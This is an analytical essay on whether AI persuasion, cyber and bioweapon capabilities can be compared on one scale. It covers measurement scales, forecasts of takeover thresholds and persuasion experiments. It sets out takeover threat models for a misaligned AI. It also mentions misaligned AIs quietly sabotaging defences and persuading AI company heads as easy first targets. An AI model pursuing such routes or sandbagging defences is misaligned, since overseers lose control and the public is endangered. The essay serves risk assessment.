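# Why AI persuasion, cyber and bioweapon capabilities are hard to compare on one scale

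## The three capabilities, their measures and what a common scale would be

Companies and governments test advanced AI systems for abilities that could do serious damage. Three of these abilities recur in debates about catastrophic risk. Persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. Cyber capability here means the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and break in through them. Bioweapon capability is the ability to make a disease agent usable as a weapon, or to help someone else do so.

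Some researchers fear that a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those of the people responsible for it, could use persuasion, cyber or bioweapon capabilities to take control of society. They disagree about which capability would reach the necessary level first, and test results do not easily settle this. Persuasion experiments measure changes in opinion, cyber tests record whether a break-in succeeded, and biology trials count the people who completed a laboratory task. Researchers have no agreed way to convert one of these results into another.

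### From misuse to takeover

Current definitions of these capabilities come largely from AI developers' own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies. It describes the biological threat as models that enable malicious actors to develop weapons capable of catastrophic harm, and the cyber threat as models that enable such actors to automate or enhance attacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. It describes advanced persuasion as models that enable robust, large-scale manipulation, such as election interference. Nearly all the policies cover biology and cyber, but only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA had a separate category for manipulation in the versions METR compared.

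Each of these definitions assumes that a human has the bad intention and the AI supplies skill, whereas in a takeover the AI would have to supply both. The difference is largest in biology, because an AI, unlike a human attacker, would need recruits, an unwitting contract laboratory or automated equipment to do the physical work. OpenAI's rules, as METR quotes them, make a similar distinction. The "High" level for biology concerns meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, while a model can reach "Critical" by completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a threat without human intervention.

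Levels like these, which trigger extra safeguards under a company's or regulator's safety rules, are called capability thresholds. A takeover threshold is the level of one capability at which a misaligned AI could gain lasting control over society mainly by using that capability. For persuasion, the AI would have to win over enough officials, soldiers or voters to gain authority, and then keep it once opponents had noticed. For cyber, it would have to seize the computer systems that a society runs on and hold them against defenders trying to get them back. For biology, it would have to release, or credibly threaten to release, an agent that left people unable to resist. Biology fits the definition worst, because a pandemic can destroy opposition without giving the AI a means of governing afterwards. A company can reasonably set its capability threshold far below any of these levels, because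 harm well short of a takeover justifies safeguards.

The qualifier "mainly by that route" is needed because no route uses one ability alone. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks AI progress towards takeover, describes one scenario built on weapons of mass destruction and another built on persuasion. It lists situational awareness (a system's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in), long-horizon planning, self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself) and cyber-offence as requirements for both. If the lists are right, an AI with no cyber skill could cross neither the persuasion threshold nor the biological one. A persuasion campaign could still need much less hacking skill than a takeover by hacking. TakeOverBench notes that experts may disagree about how likely each scenario is.

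### Capability, propensity and harm

Capability is what a system can do when someone asks it to and sets it up properly. Propensity is how likely it is to do it unprompted. Harm is the damage that follows in the world. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, in a passage that METR reproduces, treats the three separately. It requires signatories to define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities and allows them to add propensities and risk estimates.

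A model's capability can rise sharply without any visible propensity to use it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests leading AI models, covers systems released up to October 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the best success rate on the institute's tests of the skills a system would need to copy itself across the internet rose from 5% to 60%. Over the same period, the institute had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously, though this finding is weaker than it looks because models can sometimes tell a test from real use.

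The harm an AI system can do depends on its surroundings as much as on the system itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes simulated attacks on small, undefended networks in which the AI starts with access. The institute states that these results do not show how well the AI would do against defended systems. Persuasion results have a similar limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness, and that conversations like those in the study, which had a median length of 14 minutes, are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

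Almost every number in this literature measures capability. Researchers instruct the AI to persuade people or attack a network, and record how well it does. A claim that one takeover threshold will be crossed first is also about capability, because it predicts which route to takeover will become possible earliest. These tests don't measure propensity, which is whether an AI would take that route.

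### What each kind of test records

In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group, the people who did not get the treatment under test, chatted with an AI about something neutral. The result is a percentage-point shift:

shift = average final agreement of the persuaded group − average final agreement of the control group

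with a statistical adjustment for where each person started. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) uses the same difference between the two groups.

The UK AI Security Institute tests cyber capability in two ways. It gives models narrow tasks, each of which isolates a skill such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form), and it runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the AI must carry out a long, multi-step attack. The main result is the success rate, the share of attempts that the AI completes. Unlike persuasion studies, cyber tests don't measure changes in people's views, and they usually have no control group. The institute instead uses human experts to gauge how difficult the tasks are. It timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates of the time for the rest.

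Evidence on AI's biology capabilities comes either from putting questions to the AI directly or from measuring uplift, which is how much better people do with the AI than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, argues for measuring uplift because a question set does not show whether a novice can get expert-level answers from the AI or use them at the bench over a long, complicated task.

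| Domain | Who or what researchers test | What they record | Comparison group | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | People who have just talked with an AI | Percentage-point shift in average agreement on a 0–100 scale | People who had a neutral chat; in some studies also people who talked with human persuaders | 100 minus the control group's average |
| Cyber | The AI, working alone on tasks or in a cyber range | Task success rate; number of attack steps completed | Usually none; human experts' working time serves as a yardstick | 100% of attempts, or every step (32 in one range) |
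| Biology | The AI, answering questions or writing laboratory instructions; or novices working with an AI | Score on the questions or instructions; share of novices who succeed | PhD-level specialists for the AI; novices with only the internet for the uplift trials | 100% of the questions, or 10 out of 10 for instructions; for uplift, a limit set by the control group's success rate |

Expressing each result as a fraction of its maximum, using the last column, would not give a common scale because the maxima are too different. Models commonly reach 100% on a cyber test once it becomes too easy, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that the newest models it tested were already close to that on the longest narrow tasks. The maximum persuasion shift would require a whole population to end the conversation in total agreement, and the average AI effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured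 was about 14 points. The possible shift also depends on the audience, since people who already agree can't move much further. Maximum uplift similarly depends on how well novices do without the AI. If 40% of them succeed without it, the AI can add at most 60 percentage points, or multiply their success rate by 2.5.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) is the classic account of what we can infer from a number on a scale. A committee of British scientists had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, suggested that they disagreed about the meaning of the word "measurement". He defined it as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, with different rules producing scales of different strength. The weakest type only labels things, like the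 numbers on football shirts. Only the stronger types matter for AI tests.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of items. When geologists rank minerals by hardness, the ranking shows which of two minerals is harder but not by how much. Any renumbering that keeps the order preserves all the information in the scale.

An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature or calendar dates, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The rule x′ = ax + b converts such a scale into an equivalent one by changing the size of the unit and moving the zero. A day at 20°C is therefore ten degrees warmer than a day at 10°C but not twice as hot, because the same two days are at 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit.

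A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Length and a count of eggs are both measured on ratio scales. We can choose only the size of the unit (x′ = ax), so "twice as long" stays true in inches and in centimetres.

The persuasion rating is strictly an ordinal scale, because moving a person from 50 to 60 may not be the same change as moving her from 85 to 95. Stevens thought most scales in psychology were ordinal and warned that an average computed on one is wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he did not want to ban such averages because they often lead to useful results. If we assume equal steps, the rating becomes an interval scale and the shift becomes a ratio scale, just as dates have no natural zero but the time between them does. A 12-point shift is then twice a 6-point shift. In their final study, Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this assumption by recording how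 much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity, which is a ratio scale.

Success rates in cyber and biology are ratio scales because they divide one count by another. The time horizons that some testers report are also ratio scales. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The UK AI Security Institute scores laboratory instructions on a 10-point rubric, which is an ordinal scale. A score below 5 means that an essential component is missing, so the step from 4 to 5 differs in kind from the step from 8 to 9.

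However, a number can be on a ratio scale as a count but on an ordinal scale at best as a measure of the ability behind it. In tests the UK AI Security Institute published in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished a 32-step simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often, but this does not show that it has twice the cyber skill, because both models might succeed every time on an easier network.

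Statisticians have attacked the whole scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson argued in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993) that people who used it to guide statistical software ignored old criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Their objection applies to using the types as rules for choosing statistics. It is weaker against the modest use here, which is to ask what "twice as much" would mean before making such a comparison.

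Two measures of the same type can have different units. Metres and kilograms are both units on ratio scales, but a length can't be subtracted from a mass. This is easy to miss in AI testing because different quantities are reported in percentages. Ten percentage points can refer to opinion, completed attacks or successful novices, which are three different things.

### Having no shared unit, and being impossible to rank

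Two things are incommensurable when they have no shared unit. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, argues that people may still be able to rank them, because incomparability, the failure of any ranking, is a separate and stronger condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, incomparable things are always incommensurable, but incommensurable things can still be ranked.

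The oldest example is the square. Greek mathematicians found that no whole-number ratio relates its side to its diagonal, so for them the two lengths had no common unit. Anyone could still see that the diagonal was longer. Chang adds that later mathematicians placed both lengths on a single scale by admitting irrational numbers, so the missing unit reflected the state of Greek mathematics, not a permanent feature of squares. A missing unit for AI capabilities might be temporary too.

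Rankings can also be more or less precise. Chang reports the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that one can compare two poets more exactly than a poet and a historian, for whom the best available measure may be a rough range. One could compare hacking with persuasion in the same rough way.

Things can only be ranked in some particular respect. Chang's earlier *Introduction* to a 1997 volume on the subject gives the example that oranges are better than apples at preventing scurvy, while the claim that oranges are simply better has no clear meaning. The respect must also apply to both items. A 10-point shift in opinion and a completed network attack cannot be ranked by persuasiveness, since the attack persuades nobody. They could in principle be ranked by how close each shows an AI to be to a takeover. People have this respect in mind when they argue about which capability comes first,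 but none of the tests in the table measures it directly.

A common scale for the three domains could take two forms. The stronger would convert every result into a single unit, such as expected deaths or money lost. The weaker would rank results by nearness to takeover, without measuring the gaps between them. Test results in the three domains come in neither form, and people who say "persuasion comes first" or "cyber comes first" do so without a common scale. Whether the lack of a shared unit makes those claims unfounded is an open question.

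## When a claim about which comes first needs a common scale

Whether a claim about order needs a common scale depends on whether it orders dates, skills or dangers. A date claim is a prediction that AI will reach some level in one domain before it reaches some level in another. A skill claim compares how good AI is at two things, such as the claim that a model is better at persuasion than at hacking. A danger claim compares how much damage two capabilities could do. People often make more than one of these claims in the same essay, and the word "first" makes them harder to tell apart because it can mean earliest or most important.

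### What people have predicted

On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, a single sentence with no argument. Altman was predicting the order of two dates, each defined by a level of AI skill. If general intelligence includes the ability to persuade, superhuman persuasion can't arrive after superhuman general intelligence, because an AI that beats humans at everything also beats them at persuasion. His substantive prediction is therefore that the gap between the two dates will be long.

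Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, had already given reasons for a similar view in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). He argued that persuasion does not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across intellectual work. Most of the tools he described already existed in weak form, and he thought progress in language models would especially help them. He expected the tools to improve slowly, along with defences against them, and thought the resulting damage to public reasoning would be real but not massive. In his account, mostly campaigners, governments and followers of ideologies use the tools, so his timeline for persuasion tools does not date a takeover by a misaligned AI.

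The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes made the most exact of the early predictions in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She defined "highly competent persuasion" as an even chance that a person who talks to an AI avatar, after a warning that it may lie and can fake videos, will trust it above other sources for at least the next few days. She also described two moderate levels: a companion with as much influence as an opinionated partner, and an assistant that people consult before their friends. She estimated a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be technically possible at least a year before AI could do long-horizon strategic planning, and a 30% chance for each moderate level, but called the numbers "very made-up". Her main reason for expecting any gap was that developers can train persuasion on short conversations, whereas plans that run for months are much harder to train.

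Altman, Kokotajlo and Barnes all compare persuasion with general ability or planning. None of them specifically says that persuasion will come before cyber or biology capabilities.

More recent authors do rank cyber against biology. The blogger Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), he predicted that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did, because AI was improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. The last reason matters for misuse and public alarm but not for a misaligned AI, which would not need a human to choose to attack. Alexander was much less sure about superhuman persuasion. He wrote that the team only weakly predicted it was possible, and that the scenario would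 change little without it.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reached the same order a year later. Its *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) argues that cyber threats are materialising faster than others because the whole operation happens online and because training favours skills, such as coding, that developers can easily check. By contrast, propaganda has to reach an audience, and anyone following laboratory advice has to obtain materials.

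Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, ranks AI risks differently by timing and by severity. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he treats serious cyber risk as already present and writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", because it could destroy so much and is so hard to defend against. These statements are consistent because cyber risk can arrive first even if biological risk is more severe.

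Other authors' claims about danger also need to be kept separate from their claims about timing. Barnes guessed that the persuasion problem, considered separately from the wider problem of misaligned AI, was "maybe 10x smaller", but that is not an estimate of when either would arrive. In the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman explained why he worries more about an AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover. His 2023 post is not evidence for or against that worry.

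### Why dates need no shared unit

Let x(t) be an AI's score on one domain's test at date t, and let θ be the takeover threshold on that test. The date of interest is the first at which the score reaches the threshold:

T = min { t : x(t) ≥ θ }

Now convert the test to a different scale with a function g that is strictly increasing, which means that a higher score always converts to a higher number. Since g keeps the order of scores,

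x(t) ≥ θ exactly when g(x(t)) ≥ g(θ)

The converted score therefore reaches the converted threshold on the same date, T. Each domain can have its own, unrelated conversion without changing the dates T(persuasion), T(cyber) and T(biology) or their order. These dates can be compared without a common capability scale because they are all on the same calendar. Each domain's scale only needs to be ordinal.

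Comparisons of an AI's skill in different areas can depend on the units used. If an AI moves opinion by 14 points and completes 60% of cyber tasks, its cyber number is higher. Reporting the opinion shift in tenths of a point makes it 140, which reverses the order although the AI has not changed. Anyone who says that an AI is better at persuasion than at hacking therefore needs a standard that applies to both. The usual choice is human performance, which Altman used as his standard when he used the word "superhuman".

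Claims about danger fail in the same way if one author counts swung votes, another money and a third deaths. Stronger claims need a more precise scale. A bare ranking ("a pandemic would be worse than a blackout") needs only agreement about which outcome is worse. Barnes's tenfold difference needs a unit, and her text suggests that she was counting existential risk, the chance of a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's future. Claims that involve probabilities also need a unit, because nobody can weigh a likely small harm against an unlikely large one without knowing how much larger it is. CSIS separates difficulty from danger with an image of gates and ladders. A gate marks the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height shows how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the outcome would be.

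### Threshold, link and trend

A claim about when a capability will arrive doesn't need a shared unit, but it still needs three pieces of evidence: a threshold in the test's units, a link between test scores and real effects, and a trend.

The most common fault is a vague threshold. "Superhuman" could mean better than the average person or better than the best persuader alive, and AI might reach those two levels years apart. Barnes's threshold is clear, but it is based on the share of people who come to trust an AI above other sources, while the persuasion experiments measure the shift in average agreement with a policy. No formula converts one measure into the other. The right threshold also depends on whom the AI has to persuade. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies are the obvious first targets and may be unusually easy to persuade, because they are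 optimistic about AI and favour what they helped create. On that view an AI needs to persuade only a handful of people, which might take far less skill than persuading an electorate. The average shift among thousands of survey participants doesn't directly measure success with either group.

The link is the evidence that a higher score goes with a greater effect in the world. The derivation allows any conversion that keeps scores in order, and the link must also preserve order, so the score must rise whenever the real ability rises. Barnes gave a reason to doubt this for persuasion. She suspected that beliefs that mostly signal group membership are easier to change, and matter less, than beliefs that guide what people do. If so, an AI could gain points on a survey without gaining influence over anyone's conduct. The link is more direct in cyber, where breaking into a test network is the same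 sort of act as breaking into a real one.

Finally, if a score has not yet reached its threshold, someone has to project it forward. Barnes, Alexander and CSIS's arguments about training and coding are about trends, and these trends may not be independent. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), describes a fictional model whose training to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker, and whose broad scientific knowledge lets it help people design bioweapons. If one training run raises several scores together, they could reach their thresholds at nearly the same time, and small errors in the projected dates would then be enough to put them in the wrong order.

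### An invented example

Every number in this example is made up. Suppose that scores rise in a straight line.

| Domain | Score now | Rise per year | Takeover threshold | Years to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (tasks completed) | 60% | 20 points | 90% | 1.5 |
| Biology (uplift) | 1.4× | 0.3× | 2× | 2 |
| Persuasion, low threshold | 14 points | 3 points | 17 points | 1 |
| Persuasion, high threshold | 14 points | 3 points | 26 points | 4 |

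The last column is the distance to the threshold divided by the yearly rise, so cyber takes (90 − 60) ÷ 20 = 1.5 years. Persuasion comes first with the low threshold and last with the high one.

Changing the units doesn't change how long each capability takes to reach its threshold. If researchers rated opinions from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, persuasion would stand at 1.4, rise by 0.3 a year and need to reach 1.7, which would still take one year. Researchers could also express biology uplift as a difference instead of a ratio. If 20% of novices succeed without the AI, an uplift of 1.4× means that 28% succeed with it, a gain of 8 percentage points. The gain grows by 6 points a year and the threshold is a gain of 20, so reaching it still takes two years.

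Persuasion comes first if its threshold is below 18.5 points, second if it is between 18.5 and 20, and last if it is above 20. A two-point disagreement about the threshold can therefore move persuasion from first to last, and nobody has evidence that would set the threshold that precisely.

The assumed trend can reverse the order too. Suppose that cyber success rose from 40% to 60% over the past year. A forecaster might prefer to work with the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The odds rose from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. If they multiply by 2.25 every year, they reach 9:1, a 90% success rate, after about 2.2 years, and cyber falls behind biology. This is consistent with the derivation, because converting success rates to odds doesn't change the actual date. But a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, so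 a forecaster who extends a line is also assuming that the trend is straight on that scale.

### Moving thresholds, shared requirements and tests that run out

Defenders can raise a threshold while the AI is approaching it. The derivation still holds if θ changes with time, provided that the same conversion applies to score and threshold, but the forecast then depends on how much faster the score rises than the threshold. In the example, if people become warier of AI and the low persuasion threshold of 17 points rises by 1.5 points a year, the gap closes at 1.5 points a year and persuasion takes two years instead of one. If the threshold rises by 3 points a year, the gap never closes.

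People disagree about how far defences can move the thresholds. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin, responding to *AI 2027*, argued that better defences against biological attacks, hacking and persuasion would make a takeover far less certain than the scenario suggests. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, grants that careful preparation could foil any particular strategy. But he objects that the defences would have to come from a rival whose AI is both trustworthy and nearly as advanced, and he thinks a six-month lag might be too long. He also argues that if the strongest AIs are all misaligned, they can quietly do a poor job on the defences that would stop them. Another commenter, Tom Davidson, replied that a six-month lag seems tolerable because taking over and building physical defences both take years. Davidson's view implies that the thresholds would keep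 rising during the contest, whereas Kokotajlo's implies that they would stop rising at the critical time. Amodei suggests that severe biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have such an advantage in biology. If so, the biology threshold would rise more slowly than the cyber one.

Thresholds can fall as well. Barnes thought the main limit on existing persuasion was how much personal time persuaders could spend with each person. If people spend hours a day with AI companions, an AI could have a large influence without being more skilful than a human.

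Then there are routes that need several capabilities at once. TakeOverBench holds that its persuasion scenario becomes possible only when AI has every capability on its list. If no capability can stand in for another, the route opens when the slowest one arrives:

T(route) = max { T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ }

If the persuasion route also needs long-horizon planning, and AI takes five years to acquire it, the route becomes possible in five years whether the persuasion threshold is 17 or 26 points. If a biological route needed the same planning ability, and planning were the last thing missing from both, the two routes would become possible at the same time. Barnes's early-persuasion scenarios avoid this problem because companies, governments or ideological groups would do the planning.

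A claim about which threshold is reached first needs something close to a common scale when one capability can partly replace another. An AI that is good at hacking might read officials' private messages and so need less skill at persuading them. The threshold is then a set of combinations, such as 26 points on the persuasion test with weak hacking or 17 points with strong hacking. Setting that threshold requires knowing how many points of persuasion a given amount of hacking skill can replace, which is an exchange rate between the two tests.

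A test saturates when it no longer separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Scores stop rising with ability, so two models with different abilities both score close to 100%. If the takeover threshold lies beyond the range the test can measure, no score corresponds to it. Testers can build a harder test, but they have to find the threshold again on that test, and the old trend line does not carry over automatically.

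If the first model that testers examine is already above a threshold, they learn only that the crossing happened earlier, and they would have to test older models to find out when. A crossed takeover threshold might also go unnoticed, because an AI that could take over might not try. When Amodei says that cyber risk is already here, he means possible disruption of finance, infrastructure and national security, which is closer to a capability threshold than to a takeover threshold. Companies can set their capability thresholds at different distances below a takeover in different domains, so the first domain to trigger safeguards may not be the first in which a takeover becomes possible.

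### Do three thresholds already assume a common scale?

A critic could say that the derivation implicitly relies on the common scale it is supposed to avoid. Setting the three takeover thresholds at 17 points, 90% and 2× treats those scores as equivalent in some respect, and a list of equivalent scores looks like the beginning of a conversion table.

The thresholds need to share only an outcome. For each route, let P(x) be the chance that a takeover attempt mainly by that route succeeds when the AI's score in that domain is x. If we use the same probability p for every route, say 10%, each threshold is the lowest score at which P(x) reaches p. This matches one point on each test but leaves the rest of the scales unrelated, so it doesn't show whether a 20-point persuasion shift is more impressive than completing 70% of cyber tasks. Similarly, people in a town on two rivers can mark on each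 gauge the level at which that river floods the high street, then ask which river will reach its mark first, even if one gauge is in feet and the other in metres.

The critic is right, though, that any claim about dates depends on a quantity common to all three domains, the chance of a successful takeover. The value chosen for that chance, p, can change which domain comes first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a 17-point shift gives a persuasion takeover a 10% chance of success and a 26-point shift gives it 50%, while cyber reaches the same two chances at 85% and 90% of tasks. At p = 10%, persuasion takes 1 year and cyber takes 1.25 years, but at p = 50%, persuasion takes 4 years and cyber takes 1.5. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and trend but disagree about which comes first, because one means a 10% chance of success and the other means 50%.

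*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* offers a way to think about p. An AI that seeks power rationally must see at least some realistic chance of success. That rules out p near zero but does not give a number. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month may accept worse odds than one that can wait.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has observed P(x) for any route, so people have to estimate thresholds by imagining how a takeover would go. Abram Demski, another commenter in the discussion of Buterin's essay, argued that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better method than any specific plan people can think of. If so, a threshold based on an imagined plan is at best an upper limit, since a more capable system may find a plan that requires less capability. The upper limits for the three routes may not be in the same order as the actual thresholds.

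## Persuasion experiments: what a shift in attitude measures

A persuasion score is the average change in people's stated views after one conversation. Whether a score could mark a takeover threshold depends on how researchers produce it and what they are not allowed to test.

### One experiment, step by step

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the first three experiments, each person saw one of ten statements about UK policy and answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was the person's starting rating.

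Software then randomly assigned each participant to an AI told to persuade, a human persuader or the control group's neutral chat. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them comes from the conversation. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. They exchanged messages for two to ten rounds and could leave after the second. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Then they answered the same three questions again.

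People's answers drift between two ratings even when nobody argues with them, and the control group shows by how much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the persuaded group's average rises from 45 to 61 and the control group's from 47 to 49. The first group moved 16 points and the second moved 2, so the persuasion accounts for 14. Hackenburg and colleagues reach their figure by regression, a method that predicts each person's final rating from the starting rating, the policy and the type of persuader. In simplified form, the shift is

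(61 − 49) − b × (45 − 47)

where b is the number of points by which the final rating rises for each extra point at the start. If b is 1, the answer is again 14. If b is 0.9, it is 13.8.

The best human persuaders could earn a £1,000 bonus. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policies and had about eight paid hours to research them. The 19 professional canvassers, who worked for a fundraising firm, had held a median of about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

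| Human persuaders | Their shift against the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

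The intervals show how much the estimates could vary by chance, and none of them includes zero. The AI's lead over human experts in typed conversation is therefore well established for the models tested, which were all available by May 2026. Its exact size is less certain, because the lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points instead of 4.6 when the researchers analysed the first two experiments together. The choice of statistical model can produce a difference of a point or two between two persuaders.

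### Why the AI won, and when it only tied

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out whether message length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers limited one version of it to messages of about 51 words, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds. They also invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point.

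Coaching raised the debaters' score by about one point, which could easily be chance. The slowed-down AI scored the same as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6). At full speed, the AI scored about four points higher than both.

Speed and length seem to matter because they let the AI make more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and listeners were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. Thirteen groups is a small sample, and a length limit changes more than the number of claims. Still, the tie shows that the AI's lead depends on a medium that lets it write a lot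 very quickly. It might have no lead if it had to persuade a minister in a short phone call.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, an earlier and larger study published in *Science* in 2025, found the same pattern. In it, 19 AI models argued with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the listener added only 0.4 points on average.

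The *Science* study also matters for forecasts because it shows what makes models more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training, when a developer shapes how the finished model behaves, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's shift from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one of the GPT-4o versions. A forecast based only on growth in computing power would miss gains like these.

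### From opinions to donations and signatures

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to charity. They worked with a UK fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with one of 18 of the firm's canvassers, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or with an AI about a neutral topic. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the neutral conversations, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, but most of its advantage came from donors giving larger amounts.

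The same team's other study of behaviour, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), gives more reason for caution about attitude scores. The researchers asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation. A conversation averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

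The AIs and strategies that changed opinions most did not also win the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and strategy in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few cases. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight ways to win signatures.

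This casts doubt on the link between attitude scores and real influence, which forecasts depend on. If AIs rank differently by opinion change than by action, the score can rise while the ability that matters for a takeover stays the same, or the reverse. The evidence is not conclusive, because all eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing by 16 to 24 points, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the two quantities barely varies.

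Hackenburg and colleagues suggest an explanation for the mismatch. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but it won signatures mostly among people who did. Campaigners treat these as separate tasks, persuasion and mobilisation. An AI seeking power might need to persuade very few people if it could get enough existing sympathisers to act.

### What remains after ten months

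In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to everyone who had taken part. In the experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

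In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained among the participants followed up after one month. If an effect shrank by 60% every month, only about 1% would be left after five months. In the later follow-up, about 14% remained, which suggests that part of the change fades quickly and a small remainder lasts. But the two figures come from different people, models and issues, so they do not establish how the effect declines over time.

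How much this weakens the case that an AI could take over through persuasion depends on what the AI needs. Lasting control would require support that survives for years, which a single conversation does not provide. But a vote, a signature or a decision to grant access to a computer system happens once, so influence that lasts a day could be enough.

### Why the highest possible shift depends on the listeners

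On a 100-point scale, the control group's final average limits how large the shift can be. If the control group averages 40, the shift can be at most 60 points, and if it averages 80, at most 20.

An AI that always moves people a quarter of the remaining distance to full agreement would score 15 points with an audience that starts 60 points away and 5 points with one that starts 20 points away, although its skill is the same. To compare two AIs, researchers must therefore test them on the same issues with similar people.

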